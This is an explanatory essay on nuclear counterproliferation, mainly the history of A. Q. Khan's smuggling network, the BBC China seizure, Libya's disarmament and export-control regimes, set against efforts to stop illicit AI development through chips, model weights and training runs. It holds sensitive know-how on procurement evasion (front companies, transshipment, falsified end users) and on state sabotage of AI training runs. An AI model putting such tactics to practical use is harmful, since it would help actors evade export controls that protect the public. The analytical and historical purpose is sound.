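# What counterproliferation against nuclear procurement networks teaches about stopping illicit AI development

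## What must an illicit nuclear or AI programme acquire, and who tries to stop it?

Counterproliferation is action to stop, delay or undo a particular actor's acquisition of a dangerous technology. The term was developed for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and examples include spying on a buyer, seizing a crate of pumps in port and bombing a uranium plant. Nonproliferation is the wider effort to keep a dangerous technology from spreading, through treaties, norms, inspections and export rules. Its central text is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear sites.

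Officials do not agree on where counterproliferation ends and nonproliferation begins. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, puts intelligence and cyber operations, special forces and interdiction (stopping and seizing goods on their way to a barred buyer) under counterproliferation, and treaties, sanctions and export controls under nonproliferation. In *Nonproliferation with Attitude*, a speech he gave as a US assistant secretary of state, Ford (2018) said that no official definition exists and called counterproliferation "a particularly proactive piece" of nonproliferation policy. Export controls can be both. A licensing rule that binds every exporter is nonproliferation, but using it to refuse an order from a suspect firm is also counterproliferation.

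### Fissile material and the gas centrifuge

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and a device to set it off. Making the material is the hard part. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls it the most difficult step, and *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013) judges it a harder and larger task than building the weapon itself. It is also easier for outsiders to see, because it usually takes large plants or gives off detectable traces, whereas a team can put a weapon together in small laboratories (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*). Inspectors and intelligence agencies have therefore long watched the material.

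A programme can get fissile material for a weapon in two main ways. It can irradiate uranium in a reactor, which turns some of the uranium into plutonium, and then chemically separate the plutonium from the radioactive fuel. Or it can enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235. That share is about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium and about 3 to 5 per cent in civilian reactor fuel, according to exportcontrols.info's *What is a Gas Centrifuge?*. Uranium with a share of 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched, and weapon designers want more than 90 per cent.

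A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, in an upright cylinder called the rotor. In Iran's first model the rotor wall moves at about 330 metres per second, close to the speed of sound. Molecules with the heavier isotope crowd towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine achieves little, so operators pipe many together in a cascade, connecting them in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the quantity. Wood and colleagues put the separation factor of a centrifuge at 1.2 to 1.5, compared with at most 1.004 for the older method of gaseous diffusion, which forces the gas through porous barriers. A centrifuge cascade needs only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapon grade.

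Secret programmes favour the centrifuge mainly because they can hide it. A typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, much like a catering business, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant, so infrared cameras cannot pick it out. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so little gas escapes, and no sensor can detect the traces from more than a few kilometres away.

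Buyers of centrifuges can also claim a civilian purpose, because the same technology makes reactor fuel. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* explains that a civilian plant differs from a military one only in how the machines are connected, and its owner can convert it quickly. Iran planned to install 50,000 first-generation machines at Natanz, enough in theory to fuel one power reactor. Albright and colleagues calculate that 5,000 of them could make 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

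Centrifuges are still hard to build. A history in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, suggested that a country with little industry might find them easier than other enrichment methods, since they need little maintenance once the early difficulties are over. But those difficulties have lasted a decade or more. Pakistan had stolen European designs, yet all six cascades in its first plant failed within six months. Iran began in 1985 and had no plant until the early 2000s. Sweden had good funding and excellent engineers but gave up after ten years without a working prototype.

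Roughly two dozen countries have pursued or obtained nuclear weapons, and according to Albright and colleagues, almost all of them depended heavily on foreign supplies.

The physics of centrifuges determines what buyers look for. A centrifuge's output rises steeply with the speed of its rotor wall, and the top speed depends on how strong the rotor is for its weight, so buyers seek high-strength aluminium, maraging steel (a very strong nickel steel) or carbon fibre. They also need vacuum pumps and pressure gauges because the rotor spins in a vacuum, frequency converters to control the speed of the motors, and fast-acting valves to shut off the gas when a machine is about to crash. The Pakistani and Iranian designs use three of these valves per machine. To produce one bomb's worth of uranium a year, a plant needs about 1,000 centrifuges and 3,000 valves if its machines are fairly good, or 10,000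 centrifuges and 30,000 valves if each machine has a tenth of that output.

Most of these are dual-use goods, which also have ordinary civilian uses. Frequency converters run motors in many kinds of factories, and the control equipment that North Korea bought for its cascades also runs petrochemical plants. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) list many such items for control. But a sales clerk with an order for vacuum pumps cannot tell from the pumps alone where they will end up.

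### How a procurement network is built

A procurement network is the set of buyers, brokers, front companies, makers and shippers through which a programme obtains goods it may not lawfully buy. Albright and colleagues, who reconstructed many of these networks from court files and interviews, describe a fairly regular chain. Engineers in the programme list what they need, and a state procurement organisation passes the list to trading firms at home. These firms, some of them front companies, buy in their own name to hide the real end user (the body that will use the goods). They now seldom approach a foreign maker directly. Instead they hire brokers and trading companies abroad, sometimes several in a row, and the last asks a manufacturer for a quotation and falsely states who will use the goods and for what.

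The maker then ships to the declared buyer or to a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others. The goods often pass through a transshipment port such as Hong Kong, Singapore or Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates, where an intermediary can send them on under new papers. Payment moves separately through several banks under assumed names.

Iran followed this pattern when it bought valves for its Arak reactor, a plant well suited to making plutonium. From 2007 the Iranian company in charge of building the reactor sought 1,767 valves, for which it planned to pay $6 million. Most were not on any control list. The company contracted with Hossein Tanideh, an Iranian with links to firms in Turkey and Azerbaijan. He brought in Germans and German-Iranians to find makers and arrange payment. Two small companies in eastern Germany agreed to supply two of the three types of valve.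 The smugglers could not get the most sensitive type in Germany, so they turned to an Indian manufacturer, and 856 valves went from India to Turkey and on to Iran. The smugglers delivered 1,163 valves in all. Police in Turkey and Germany arrested Tanideh and other leading participants.

Deception at the shipping stage can be simple. In 2011 Shahab Ghasri, who ran a small trading company in Sweden, gave customs papers that listed a buyer in a third country for eleven valves, then changed the name and address on the air waybill to those of a recipient in Iran. Swedish officers, who already suspected him, inspected the goods and found the valves.

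Arrests of this kind rarely reach the people who decide what to buy. Several companies separate them from any seller, and Iran has often treated its foreign buyers as expendable and easy to replace. The buyers are also hard to spot. Suppliers whom Iran had targeted told Albright and colleagues that fewer than one enquiry in a hundred would look suspicious. A procurement network can also start selling. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan bought for his own country's programme, then went on to supply Iran, Libya and North Korea.

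### Chips, weights and training runs

The AI equivalent of the bomb programme is an effort to obtain a model that could, for instance, help its owner attack power grids or design a pathogen. Developers produce such a model in a training run, a long computation in which thousands of AI chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation.

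A developer starting from nothing needs AI chips (processors built for these calculations), a data centre to hold them, a large and steady supply of electricity, data, and skilled people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats the chips as the decisive input. It reports that leading companies spend far more on computing power than on researchers or data, and that the amount of computation used to build a model correlates at over 95 per cent with its performance on standard tests. That correlation comes from models built by competent teams, so it is weak evidence of what a buyer with chips but no such team could do. The paper argues that governments should treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, though that comparison is disputed.

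Chips, weights and training efforts are separate targets because a government has to act against each in a different way. Chips are physical goods that factories make and carriers move, so customs officers can seize them and inspectors can count them. Losing a shipment delays the buyer and costs it money, but any chips already delivered keep working.

A model's weights are information, so a thief can copy them and leave the original file in place. The thief avoids the whole cost of training and needs far fewer chips to run the model than to train one. Customs officers don't see the copy cross a border, so the first line of defence is the security of the company that trained the model, including its checks on its own staff.

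A training run takes place at one or more physical sites, lasts weeks or months, draws a great deal of power and depends on thousands of machines working together. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a rival state could interfere by corrupting the data, quietly degrading the computation, attacking the cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, striking the building. Once the run has finished, its result is a file that the owner can copy and move, so wrecking the data centre no longer removes it.

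### The agencies and their tools

In the United States the work falls to the Departments of Defense, State, Energy, the Treasury, Commerce and Justice and to the intelligence agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Counterproliferation in U.S. Policy*. The same report describes the Proliferation Security Initiative, through which Washington and its partners coordinate the seizure of weapons-related cargo. Other governments have their own customs services, prosecutors and spies. Between them they use seven main tools:

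- Intelligence: agencies find out who is buying what, and for whom.
- Export controls: governments require a licence to sell listed goods abroad, and a catch-all control extends the rule to unlisted goods that the exporter knows are meant for a restricted programme.
- Cargo searches: customs officers and navies stop shipments and seize what they find.
- Prosecution: courts punish brokers and smugglers whom the police can reach.
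- Sanctions: governments and the UN Security Council cut named people and firms off from trade and banking.
- Inspection: officials visit a site to check that goods or materials are where, and used as, the owner declared.
- Sabotage: a state damages the programme itself, by computer attack, covert action or open force.

### Who counts as a hostile actor

Official descriptions of counterproliferation's targets are broad. The US Department of Defense's Counterproliferation Initiative, launched in December 1993, was concerned with "irresponsible states or terrorist groups", according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Counterproliferation Initiative*. *What We Do*, a US intelligence page from the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, covers states, terrorists and armed groups, as well as the suppliers who serve them.

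Lists that name possible buyers are more awkward. In 2013 Albright and colleagues listed who might use illicit nuclear trade over the following five to ten years. The list included Iran and North Korea, both under UN sanctions, along with al-Qaeda and transnational smuggling networks. It also included India, Pakistan, Israel "on occasion", and, at low probability, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Several of these are close partners of the United States, but they were listed for what they might buy, regardless of their relations with Washington.

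Terrorist groups and states also require different defences. Few analysts expect a terrorist group to enrich its own uranium, so it would have to steal or buy the finished material. Guarding existing stocks therefore matters more than monitoring the trade in enrichment equipment such as pumps. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI. In their scheme, rival great powers restrain each other by threatening sabotage, while all of them keep chips and weights from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. China is hard to place in this scheme. As a great power, it is supposed to share the interest in keeping AI from terrorists, but the paper's example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes licensed chips to China.

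The governments on such lists often reject the label. Iran has insisted that its enrichment programme is peaceful, and in May 2008 the IAEA still could not certify that it was. Wood and colleagues found that many states that oppose nuclear weapons also resent the control system as unfair, because the original nuclear powers kept their arsenals while everyone else accepted permanent inspection. Officials in the nuclear field can still appeal to a treaty, and in July 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. No treaty forbids a country to train a powerful AI model. Whether a sale of advanced chips to a Chinese company is illicit depends on the laws of the exporting countries, above all those of the United States. The Chinese government rejects the American controls as an abuse of national security to hold back its industry.

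## How was the Khan network discovered, and why did it run for so long?

A. Q. Khan, who first bought nuclear technology for Pakistan and later sold it, ran his network for nearly thirty years. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) reports that American and other intelligence agencies had watched him since the late 1970s. He kept operating through the 1980s largely because the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. After 2000, when the agencies had infiltrated the network, they let it run for three more years to learn more about it.

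### Stolen designs and a useful ally

Khan joined an Amsterdam engineering firm in May 1972. The firm was a major subcontractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that develops centrifuges for civilian use. His clearance covered only papers marked confidential, but over three and a half years he gained access to top-secret files on every part of the process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005).

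India had defeated Pakistan in December 1971, and Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, wanted a bomb. Khan wrote to him and offered to help. According to *Shopping for Bombs* (Corera, 2006), he was told to go back to the Netherlands and collect what he could. Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied designs and, almost as useful, knowledge of which company made each part. His buyers then took the drawings to those suppliers at home. If a supplier asked $1,000 for a part, they would offer $1,500, which gave the supplier a good reason to keep quiet.

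Corera reports a suspicion that Dutch security agencies and the CIA were already watching Khan in those years but didn't think him worth stopping. Few people in Europe believed that a country like Pakistan could master enrichment. Europeans began to take notice in 1978, after a British company sold Pakistan high-frequency electronics of a kind used in centrifuge plants. The inquiries that followed pointed to Khan. President Carter cut off American aid to Pakistan in April 1979.

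In December of that year the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main channel for American aid to the Afghan resistance. The United States resumed its support for Pakistan, and through the 1980s sent it about $600 million a year in military and economic assistance. American law required the government to certify every year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear bomb. The administration kept certifying this, although by Corera's account Pakistan effectively had one by the late 1980s and officials could see that it did. Sanctions returned only in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. The Dutch attempt to prosecute Khan also failed. A court convicted him in his absence in 1983 for writing letters that asked for classified information, but the conviction was overturned because he had never received a proper summons.

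A former CIA officer told the Los Angeles Times that the Reagan administration had "incontrovertible" knowledge of Pakistan's nuclear progress and of Khan's part in it. The administration nevertheless gave priority to the war in Afghanistan and left Khan's European suppliers alone. Khan was still mainly a buyer then, but he later sold through those same suppliers.

### From buying to selling

The first big sale known to investigators took place in a Dubai hotel room in 1987, when Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of centrifuge designs. Several European businessmen attended, but Khan did not, and he received less than a quarter of the money. Corera suspects that the businessmen, who had profited from Pakistan's orders and wanted new customers, were driving the deal.

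The CIA heard in 1989 that Khan was supplying Iran, but it lost track of the dealings. Robert Einhorn, who joined the State Department's nonproliferation bureau in 1991, told the Los Angeles Times that officials knew Khan travelled a great deal and assumed he was importing. They thought Iran had turned to Russia. But in 1994 or 1995 Khan had two containers of used centrifuges sent to Iran. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who became the network's chief organiser, arranged the shipping. According to a statement by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), Tahir later told police that the Iranians had paid about $3 million in cash, carried in two briefcases.

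These machines were P1s, Pakistan's first model, which has an aluminium rotor. Pakistan was replacing them with the P2, which has a faster maraging-steel rotor. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein) estimates that Iran bought 500 machines in the mid-1990s, which could have made only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year. The drawings helped Iran more, because they let its engineers skip much of the hardest research. Outsiders do not know whether Iran also received a weapon design. A newspaper reported that the CIA had found sales of "weapons components" to Iran, but the agency meant centrifuge parts, according to *Pakistan Aided Iran With Centrifuge Technology* (Kerr, 2004).

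Khan looked for other customers too. An intermediary offered Iraq centrifuges and a bomb design in October 1990, but the Iraqis suspected a trap and asked for a sample first. North Korea traded missile technology for centrifuge technology. American intelligence detected signs of the trade in late 1998, and in January 1999 Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, asked Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to stop it. Sharif replied that nothing nuclear was taking place. A retired Pakistani brigadier later said that the American warnings had been too vague to act on. That explanation suited Pakistan, but Washington had been unwilling or unable to show Pakistan its evidence.

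Libya eventually became the network's largest customer. Khan first offered it centrifuges in January 1984, but Libya declined because it lacked the people and the industry, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). UN sanctions stalled a 1991 deal, and much of the equipment sat in storage in Dubai. Libya returned to the network in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 assembled P1 centrifuges and parts for another 200. After two sample P2 centrifuges arrived in September 2000, it ordered 5,000 more, then raised the order to 10,000. It also ordered the piping, vacuum equipment and drive systems for a complete plant.

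A P2 has roughly a hundred different components, so the order came to about a million parts. Khan had them made outside Pakistan. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies. A South African company, Tradefin Engineering, built the equipment that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges and draws it out. It also tried and failed to make the steel rotors.

In Malaysia, Tahir placed an order with Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), which had a factory in Shah Alam with about thirty permanent staff. He told the company that the parts were for the oil and gas industry. He also sent a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, who supervised the machining and took back the drawings whenever a component was finished. Tinner said he was guarding trade secrets, and the staff believed him. The factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminium of a grade that no export rule covered, and sent four consignments of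 parts to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. When the police later showed photographs of the parts to Malaysia's nuclear licensing board, its experts could not say for certain what the parts were.

### Inside the network

Khan made himself easier to watch by expanding abroad. In Pakistan, the authorities had guarded him and his laboratory, and American spies found both very hard to reach. General Pervez Musharraf, who seized power in October 1999, imposed audits on the laboratory and eventually forced Khan out as its head. The Libyan order was growing at the same time, so Khan relied more on partners overseas. The Americans probably exploited this by intercepting telephone calls and e-mail, according to the Los Angeles Times.

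The agencies also recruited people. WHYY's *Peddling armageddon*, a radio interview with the journalist Douglas Frantz, mentions a Swiss machinist whom an agent code-named Mad Dog recruited with drinks, dinners and blackmail. The CIA also penetrated the Malaysian factory. James Lawler, the officer who led these operations, spied on the network and sabotaged it, according to Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025).

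It is uncertain how far up the network intelligence agencies had penetrated. Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* cites a Libyan source who said Tripoli suspected Tahir himself of being the informant. The suspicion arose because CIA officers had played the Libyans a tape of a 1997 meeting in Casablanca attended only by Khan, Tahir and two Libyans. The tape could equally have come from a hidden microphone. If the CIA had it in 1997, it is odd that British and American intelligence still only "thought" in April 2000 that the network's Middle Eastern customer was Libya.

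The record is clearer on what the two countries' intelligence services knew after that. By September 2000 they had learned that the network was mass-producing centrifuge parts. In March 2002 they concluded that it had moved its base to Dubai and was manufacturing in Malaysia. A few months later they concluded that it was central to a Libyan weapons programme. In January 2003 the British worried that letting Khan continue had become dangerous.

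Officials had several reasons for holding back. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the United States, feared that any action would reveal how it listened and ruin a system that had cost millions. Officials also doubted that they had found the whole network. They considered blowing up plants in Malaysia but decided against it. Above all, they did not know what to do about Khan himself, a national hero whom Pakistan would not readily give up. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United States needed Pakistan again, this time against al-Qaeda and the Taliban.

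The network kept delivering in the meantime. Libya received about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride in 2000 and 2001, machine tools for its own workshop in late 2001, and drawings of a nuclear warhead in late 2001 or early 2002. Crates of P2 parts began to arrive in December 2002. North Korea is thought to have received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. In Dubai, members of the network started copying the centrifuge designs onto compact discs in 2002. That summer they realised that someone was watching them and began shredding papers and deleting e-mails, so the agencies had already lost some of the secrecy they were protecting.

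### The search of the BBC China

In August 2003 British intelligence received a tip that a shipment was about to leave the Malaysian factory for Libya. Spy satellites followed the five containers to Dubai. There, according to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, someone relabelled the contents "used machinery" and moved them to the BBC China, a German-owned ship that sailed through the Suez Canal towards Tripoli.

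American and British officials alerted the German government, and the ship's owners were brought into the plan. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reports that a US Navy vessel escorted the ship to port, and cites an American official who credited the new Proliferation Security Initiative. Time reports that Italian coast-guard cutters escorted it. The BBC China reached Taranto, in southern Italy, on 4 October. According to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), the authorities gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted, and US military trucks took the containers to a guarded warehouse nearby. The American and British governments kept the operation secret.

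The containers held about 25,000 aluminium parts in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The parts included no rotors, but there were 2,208 outer casings, which at one per machine would have been enough for about a fifth of Libya's order.

The authorities who seized the ship missed one container of P2 parts, which reached Libya in March 2004, according to a footnote in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). Libya, which had by then renounced its weapons programme, reported the container to the inspectors, and the container then left the country.

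How the container reached Libya is less clear. A Guardian report in the Mail & Guardian (2004) said the BBC China sailed on from Italy with the container still aboard, and IAEA officials also placed it on that ship, according to the Arms Control Association (2004). A Reuters report in the Business Recorder (2004) described a separate shipment, which the network had assembled in Turkey and sent through Dubai. The accounts are partly compatible, since Turkish goods could have been loaded onto the ship in Dubai. Tahir told the police that a Turkish supplier's consignment had been on board and had gone through untouched, although he described it as castings and a dynamo for the Libyan workshop. But the container took five months to arrive, and a ship needs only a few days to cross from Taranto to Tripoli.

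People unloading a ship from a list of container numbers will find only the listed containers. Tahir claimed that two weeks after the seizure he sent electrical cabinets and voltage regulators to Libya through Dubai without any trouble. If this is true, the agencies knew much more about the Malaysian side of the business than the Turkish side, and deliveries stopped only because Libya gave up its weapons program.

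### What Libya handed over

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would abandon its nuclear, chemical and long-range missile programmes. American, British and IAEA teams arrived in January to dismantle about 500 tons of nuclear equipment.

Little of it had ever worked. Inspectors found the new P2 parts still in unopened boxes, with no rotating parts among them. Libya had run a few successful tests of single P1 machines. It had begun to install three small cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had finished none when it moved the equipment for security reasons in April 2002. A uranium-processing plant that Libya bought in 1986 had come without assembly instructions and could not make the gas that centrifuges need. Libya had asked the network for 20 tonnes of that gas and received about two.

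Albright and Hinderstein judged in 2005 that Libya could have had the centrifuge plant assembled in four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. That estimate looks too short, because it assumes that someone would have supplied 10,000 steel rotors, the hardest part of a centrifuge to make, which the South African workshop had already failed to produce. It also assumes that Libya could have run the plant. Foreign experts had trained its engineers in welding, vacuum work and quality control, but by Libya's account nobody had trained them to assemble or operate a centrifuge.

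The warhead papers were more alarming. The Libyans handed them over in two plastic shopping bags, one holding about a hundred production drawings and the other hundreds of pages of notes, apparently from lectures that Chinese experts had given to Pakistanis in the early 1980s. The design was for a warhead of about 500 kilograms that China had tested in 1966, and the set of drawings was 95 to 97 per cent complete. The warhead was too big for Libya's missiles but would have fitted those of Iran or North Korea. The IAEA found no sign that Libya had used the papers, and concluded that Libya could not have made the components. The agency was more worried that the network's members held much of their sensitive information, including some on weapon design, in electronic form.

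### Why Gaddafi gave way

Douglas Feith, then a senior Pentagon official, said Gaddafi "decided he was going to come clean" once President Bush had shown how dangerous it was to go on as before (The Washington Times, 2004). The timing gives this some support, since Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam approached British intelligence in March 2003, the month the United States and Britain invaded Iraq. But Gaddafi had been trying for years to mend relations with the West, mainly because sanctions were hurting Libya's economy, so the invasion probably hastened a change that had already begun.

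American officials involved in the seizure told the Los Angeles Times that the loss of the cargo finally persuaded Gaddafi to give up his nuclear program. They had an interest in believing this, because it credited their own work. CIA and MI6 officers had made their first secret visit to Libyan sites in September, before the ship reached Taranto, so the talks were already well advanced.

Still, Libya kept taking deliveries from the network throughout those talks, and in August the two sides had not yet agreed. Gaddafi may have hoped to get the sanctions lifted and keep the centrifuges. In RUSI's account, which fits the dates better, the seizure had a narrower role. It showed the Libyans how much the other side knew and left them less room to bargain. Even on the second visit, in December, the inspectors struggled to get the Libyans to disclose everything. Sanctions, and to a lesser extent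 the Iraq war, seem to explain why Gaddafi negotiated, and the seizure seems to explain why he disclosed so much. He was also giving up less than he had paid for. The CIA believed that Khan had charged him $100 million, but when its officers mentioned that figure, the Libyans said they had thought the price was $200 million.

### How Khan and his partners were dealt with

A few months before Libya's announcement, George Tenet, the CIA's director, had confronted Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, with the evidence in a New York hotel room. Lawler recalls that Musharraf was furious with Khan, but Musharraf did not arrest him. Findings in Iran added to the pressure. In February 2003 IAEA inspectors had visited the centrifuge plant at Natanz, and one of them, who had worked at Urenco in the 1970s, recognised the machines down to the millimetre. At the end of January 2004 Colin Powell, the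 US secretary of state, told Musharraf by phone that Washington would go public within weeks.

Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004 and said he had acted alone. Musharraf pardoned him at once and confined him to his house in Islamabad. The Pakistani government never let foreign investigators question him directly and only passed on written questions. It detained many other Pakistanis but, as of 2006, had prosecuted none. Khan died in 2021.

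His partners abroad fared little worse. Malaysia arrested Tahir in May 2004 under a security law that allows detention without trial, and had released him by June 2008. The Taipei Times (2008) reported that the official who announced his release did not say whether investigators had found him innocent. Malaysian police cleared SCOPE. In South Africa, Johan Meyer of Tradefin admitted to prosecutors that he had known his equipment was for an enrichment plant. After Libya's disclosure, he and another accused middleman, Gerhard Wisser, had exchanged text messages that included "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all" and "They fed us to the dogs," according to Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network*.

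By September 2006, nearly three years after the seizure, courts had convicted very few of the network's members, and the German trial of Gotthard Lerch, a close associate of Khan's, had just collapsed. Corera says convictions were rare mainly because prosecutors had to prove that a defendant knew what a part was for, and intelligence agencies would not release much of the evidence. Suppliers convicted in earlier years had typically served a year or two, a small risk for a contract worth millions.

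### Was it right to wait?

Einhorn said that the United States could have stopped the parts of the network it knew about "at any time". Officials debated whether to do that or keep watching until they could shut down the whole network. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation when Libya gave up its equipment, called the result a textbook case of government doing things right. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, could not see what the waiting had gained, given what Iran and North Korea had received. Frantz likewise thinks that the CIA failed to act on what it learned, though it infiltrated the network brilliantly.

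Perkovich's complaint is strongest for the 1980s and 1990s, when Iran got its designs and its first centrifuges. By 2023 Iran had developed at least ten centrifuge models, though researchers still disagree about how much Khan contributed to that progress. But governments in those earlier decades had chosen to tolerate Khan's buying and then largely failed to notice that he was also selling, so they were not patiently watching his sales.

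The three years after 2000 are easier to defend. The United States eventually obtained nearly everything that Libya is known to have received for its centrifuge plant in that time. Sources inside the network take years to recruit, and the agencies did much worse in Iraq and Iran, where they seem to have had none as good. The sources also made the seizure possible. Besides taking parts off the market, it gave officials crates of centrifuge casings that they could show to a foreign government without revealing their sources.

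But the agencies could probably have obtained such evidence sooner. They knew about the Malaysian production by March 2002, and the shipment they stopped was the factory's fourth. If they had seized the first, in December 2002, they might have shut down the network ten months earlier. Even that would have been too late to prevent the sale of the warhead drawings. For that, they would have had to act in 2000 or 2001, when their only evidence was intercepts and informers' reports, and Pakistan had already dismissed one warning based on reports of that kind. Libya handed over its drawings, but nobody has established how many copies the sellers had made.

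## How did nuclear buyers get past export controls, and what made the controls work?

Khan's first buyers in Europe rarely had to break export law, because much of what they wanted was not on any control list. The main supplier countries took until 1992 to agree on a list that covered these items.

### The first lists

India set off a nuclear device in May 1974 using Canadian and American technology, including a research reactor that Canada had supplied without requiring inspections. The following year seven supplier countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began the meetings in London that led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In February 1978 fifteen governments published common guidelines and a "trigger list" of reactors, enrichment equipment and other goods made specially for nuclear use. Selling a listed item triggers a requirement that the buyer accept IAEA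 inspection.

The list left out dual-use goods, which officials then called "grey areas". Drawing on British government files, Stewart (2025) explains in *Finally a functional regime* that the members argued mainly about whether a buyer must open all its nuclear sites to inspectors or only the imported plant, and France would not agree to the stricter rule. The Carter administration then turned to reprocessing, the separation of plutonium from used fuel, and took it to a different forum. After meeting in September 1977, the full group did not meet again until March 1991.

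### Pakistan's inverters and steel

Pakistan did most of its buying for centrifuges in that gap. Centrifuges need frequency converters, also called inverters, with an especially high operating frequency. British officials knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy some, and inferred that it was building a centrifuge plant.

Pakistan had posted purchasing agents to its embassies, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They did not have to hide the end user very carefully, because a company selling unlisted goods needed no licence and so no official had to ask where the goods were going. Maraging steel, the metal used for centrifuge rotors, needed no licence either. In the late 1970s a Dutch company, Van Doorne Transmissie, sold Pakistan several thousand tubes of it.

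Britain decided to control exports of inverters in October 1978, after officials met Emerson, the manufacturer. A Department of Trade official gave way reluctantly, doubting that the control would work and fearing for ordinary trade. He assumed that officials would refuse a licence only if the inverters could be used with centrifuges and probably would be. Pakistan already had working centrifuges by the time Britain approached five countries that made such inverters and six more that might. Britain did not approach a third group that could have made them if they wished, including the Soviet Union, China, India and South Africa.

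Stewart's own evidence suggests that the lack of a forum in which suppliers could agree on controls, which he largely blames for the delay, was only part of the problem. Britain was warned in 1976 and could have controlled its own exports without anyone's agreement. When it did approach other governments, it avoided the suppliers' group for reasons that regular meetings would not have removed. France disliked formal approaches, and Britain feared that the Soviet Union would use the affair to draw Pakistan closer.

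In 1981 Britain proposed controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee, a group of supplier countries that interprets the export rules in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The committee's mandate covered only goods specially designed for nuclear use, so the resulting controls were narrow. Outside the committee, governments adopted dual-use controls one at a time through the 1980s, and coverage varied widely.

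### Iraq's European suppliers

Iraq used this patchwork of export controls to buy unlisted goods and build listed ones from them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* describes this as a large part of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. A rule against selling centrifuge parts does not stop a buyer who can get the metal and machine tools to make them domestically.

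Iraq also needed centrifuge designs. At least two experts from MAN Technologie, a German company that worked with Urenco, gave Iraq blueprints for an early German centrifuge and a nearly complete set for an advanced carbon-fibre model. A consultant can deliver that kind of help on a visit, leaving customs officers nothing to search for. Iraq planned to have 500 of the simpler machines running in a cascade in 1996.

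Intelligence analysts who tracked Iraq's purchases in Europe during the 1980s suspected that it was making progress with centrifuges, but they did not see how large the programme was until inspectors entered the country after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's buying looked less alarming than Pakistan's because Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted inspection of its declared sites. Only some of the European companies knew what they were supplying (Saunders, 2001, *New Approaches to Nonproliferation*). The Dutch government had tightened security in its centrifuge industry after Khan's thefts, but Germany did not learn from the Dutch experience until MAN's experts had given Iraq centrifuge designs.

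### The dual-use list, shared refusals and the catch-all

The discovery of Iraq's programme brought the suppliers' group back together. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, later said that officials already knew about the problem, but Iraq had created the support for solving it. His group met four times in nine months, and the members adopted a list in Warsaw in April 1992. The list had some 65 items and took effect on 1 January 1993, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. The British Ministry of Defence, however, worried that other members might apply the new rules to Britain and make it harder to buy parts for British nuclear weapons.

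The members also agreed to tell one another when they refused a licence for dual-use goods. After receiving a notice, a member may not approve such a sale without first consulting the government that refused it. This matters because buyers often send the same request to several suppliers, as RUSI's *The nuclear black market* explains. The notices circulated slowly at first, but by 1994 the members were moving to a shared computer system.

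A refusal notice identifies a buyer by name, so the buyer can evade it by using a new front company. The notices also go only to the group's members. There were 48 in 2026, not including Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, both of which Khan's partners had used. Membership did not always prevent the trade either, since workshops in Turkey and South Africa took on work for Libya after both countries had joined. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the group takes no joint decisions on licences. Each government applies the guidelines through its own law, according to the group's own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

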